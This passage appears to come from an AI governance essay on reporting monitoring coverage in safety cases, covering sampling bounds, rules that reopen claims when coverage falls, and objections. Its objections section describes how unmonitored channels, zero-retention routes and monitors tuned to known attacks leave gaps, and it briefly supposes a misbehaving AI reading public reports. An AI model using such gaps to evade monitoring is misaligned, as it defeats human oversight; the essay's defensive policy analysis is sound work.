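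The developer reviewed the same share of both the API and the app, but the bound for the API is three times as high because its sample is smaller. The date of the last change lets a reader who compares September with July see that the developer altered the API's monitoring in between. A developer that changes its monitor can run the old and new versions side by side for a month to show how much of any later change in the count is due to the monitor.

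A safety case should also include a rule that a fall in coverage reopens the claim. Coverage would then be an indicator with its own threshold, in the terms of UL 4600. If the monthly sample fell below 700,000, the developer would have to restore it, restate the claim with a higher bound or withdraw the claim. Two proposals suggest how quickly the developer should act. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, ask for a comprehensive update within 14 days when something significantly invalidates a developer's safety case for internal use. Clymer and colleagues allow a month to correct a deployment whose risk is rising, but call that figure an arbitrary stand-in. Since restating a bound takes only arithmetic, 14 days seems long enough.

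The same reasoning appears in robot safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that evidence for one configuration cannot be assumed to remain valid after a material change.

The rule also works without establishing why monitoring fell. *Ethiopia towards polio eradication* reports that testing for sudden paralysis fell by 34% worldwide and by 46% in Africa in 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the work. Nobody was trying to hide polio cases, but the drop in testing still made that year's case counts weaker evidence. A developer that cuts monitoring would have to reopen its claim whether it did so to save money, to protect privacy or to hide something, and could explain its reasons afterwards.

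A developer could try to avoid the rule by setting its threshold very low from the start, but it would then have to publish a high bound from the start too. If it published no coverage figure, readers could presume that coverage was low, much as courts under the EU's new product liability rules presume a defect when a company withholds evidence.

### Existing proposals and commitments

Mengesha and colleagues address missing data in public records of AI harm. They list four problems with raw counts, one of which is that people treat sparse data as absence of harm, and they propose separating the amount of harm from the amount of use. Analysts use direct measurements where they exist, combine partial sources where they don't, and ask experts as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as from 10 to more than 1,000 cases, the analysts give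 no estimate and report that the evidence cannot support one.

Their main example concerns chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among Americans who seek support. A news-based incident database contained two matching cases for 2024. Using OpenAI's published rates, the researchers estimated about 2.4 million such conversations that year and 4 million in 2025. They also estimated that conversations in which people sought this support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. These estimates suggest that the chatbots became less harmful per conversation, but the researchers' model gave that a probability of only 58.6%. The estimates of harmful conversations are rough because they apply a rate that OpenAI published in October 2025 to both years and to every company's chatbot. Even if they are a thousand times too high, the database missed nearly all of these conversations.

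The researchers also argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. They note that this works only if the measurement method stays fixed. A developer that reduces its sample between the two periods breaks that condition, which is another reason to publish the date of the last change. The researchers had to abstain on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, where attackers do not announce themselves. An analyst can abstain, but a safety case cannot treat an abstention as support, so its author would have to leave the claim unproven.

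Delaney and colleagues ask for much of what a coverage table needs in their guide for developers' reports on internal use. They ask developers to describe what their monitors look for, how often they run, what fraction of known bad behaviour they flag and how often they raise false alarms. They also ask developers to explain any omission, because readers otherwise can't tell whether it was deliberate or a gap in the assessment. But the guide's list of monitoring evidence doesn't include the share of sessions examined. A developer could follow it closely and report 90% sensitivity for a monitor without having to disclose that it reads only one session in a hundred.

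Developers' own commitments are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. For checking whether safeguards remain effective, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

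Anthropic's framework had the closest equivalent to a reopening rule. For models under ASL-3 safeguards, it required Anthropic to specify in advance the evidence that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to review performance "on a reasonable cadence". A minimum of 700,000 random reviews a month would be a natural example of such evidence. Google DeepMind said only that it may update its safety cases and mitigations if post-release monitoring makes this necessary. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's August report on internal monitoring gave coverage rates, which suggests developers can provide these figures if they choose.

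### Objections to coverage reporting

The most serious objection to publishing coverage is that abusers could see where nobody is looking. This is a serious risk for the reseller's row in the table, but much less of one for the app and the API, where nobody can tell which conversations a random sample will include. With 10% coverage and 50% sensitivity, someone who sends 20 harmful requests has a 64% chance that the monitor flags at least one, and someone who sends 50 has a 92% chance. Knowing the coverage rate would help abusers only if it led them to send fewer requests.

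A developer could therefore publish its overall sampling rate and give the figures for each channel to an auditor or regulator in confidence. The auditor could then state publicly whether the unmonitored channels are large enough to undermine the safety claim, without naming them. The developer could publish the older channel figures once it has closed the gaps. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for defences against malicious insiders, and note that companies rarely publish penetration test results for the same reason. They also want developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read a public report.

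Secrecy about a monitoring gap is harder to justify when abusers can already find the gap. OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's announcements describe which customers can have zero data retention, because both companies want to sell it. Anyone looking for an unlogged route can read these pages too. A company that withholds the share of its traffic taking this route mostly keeps that figure from regulators and the public.

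Another objection is that a developer can make its sensitivity test easy. Suppose it plants 150 attacks that its monitor has already learned to recognise and catches 135 of them. It can report 90% sensitivity, and after a million random reviews with no detections its bound is 3.3 per million. If outsiders add 50 recent attacks and the monitor catches five, sensitivity on the new attacks is 10%, and the bound for attacks like those would be 30 per million. Both sensitivity figures are accurate for the attacks tested, but real attackers are more likely to use the new methods.

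Outsiders should therefore write the tests, include attacks that appeared after the monitor's last update, and send them from accounts the developer cannot identify. The red team in Clymer and colleagues' example must be more skilled than a typical novice attacker, have comparable resources and be paid for success, and the same requirements would suit these testers. The developer could see the test cases afterwards and object to any that were not really harmful.

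Developers have so far promised outside testers very little. Ten of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on letting third parties repeat their safeguard tests. None committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A regulator or a pooled industry fund should choose and pay the testers, so that they do not depend on the developer for work.
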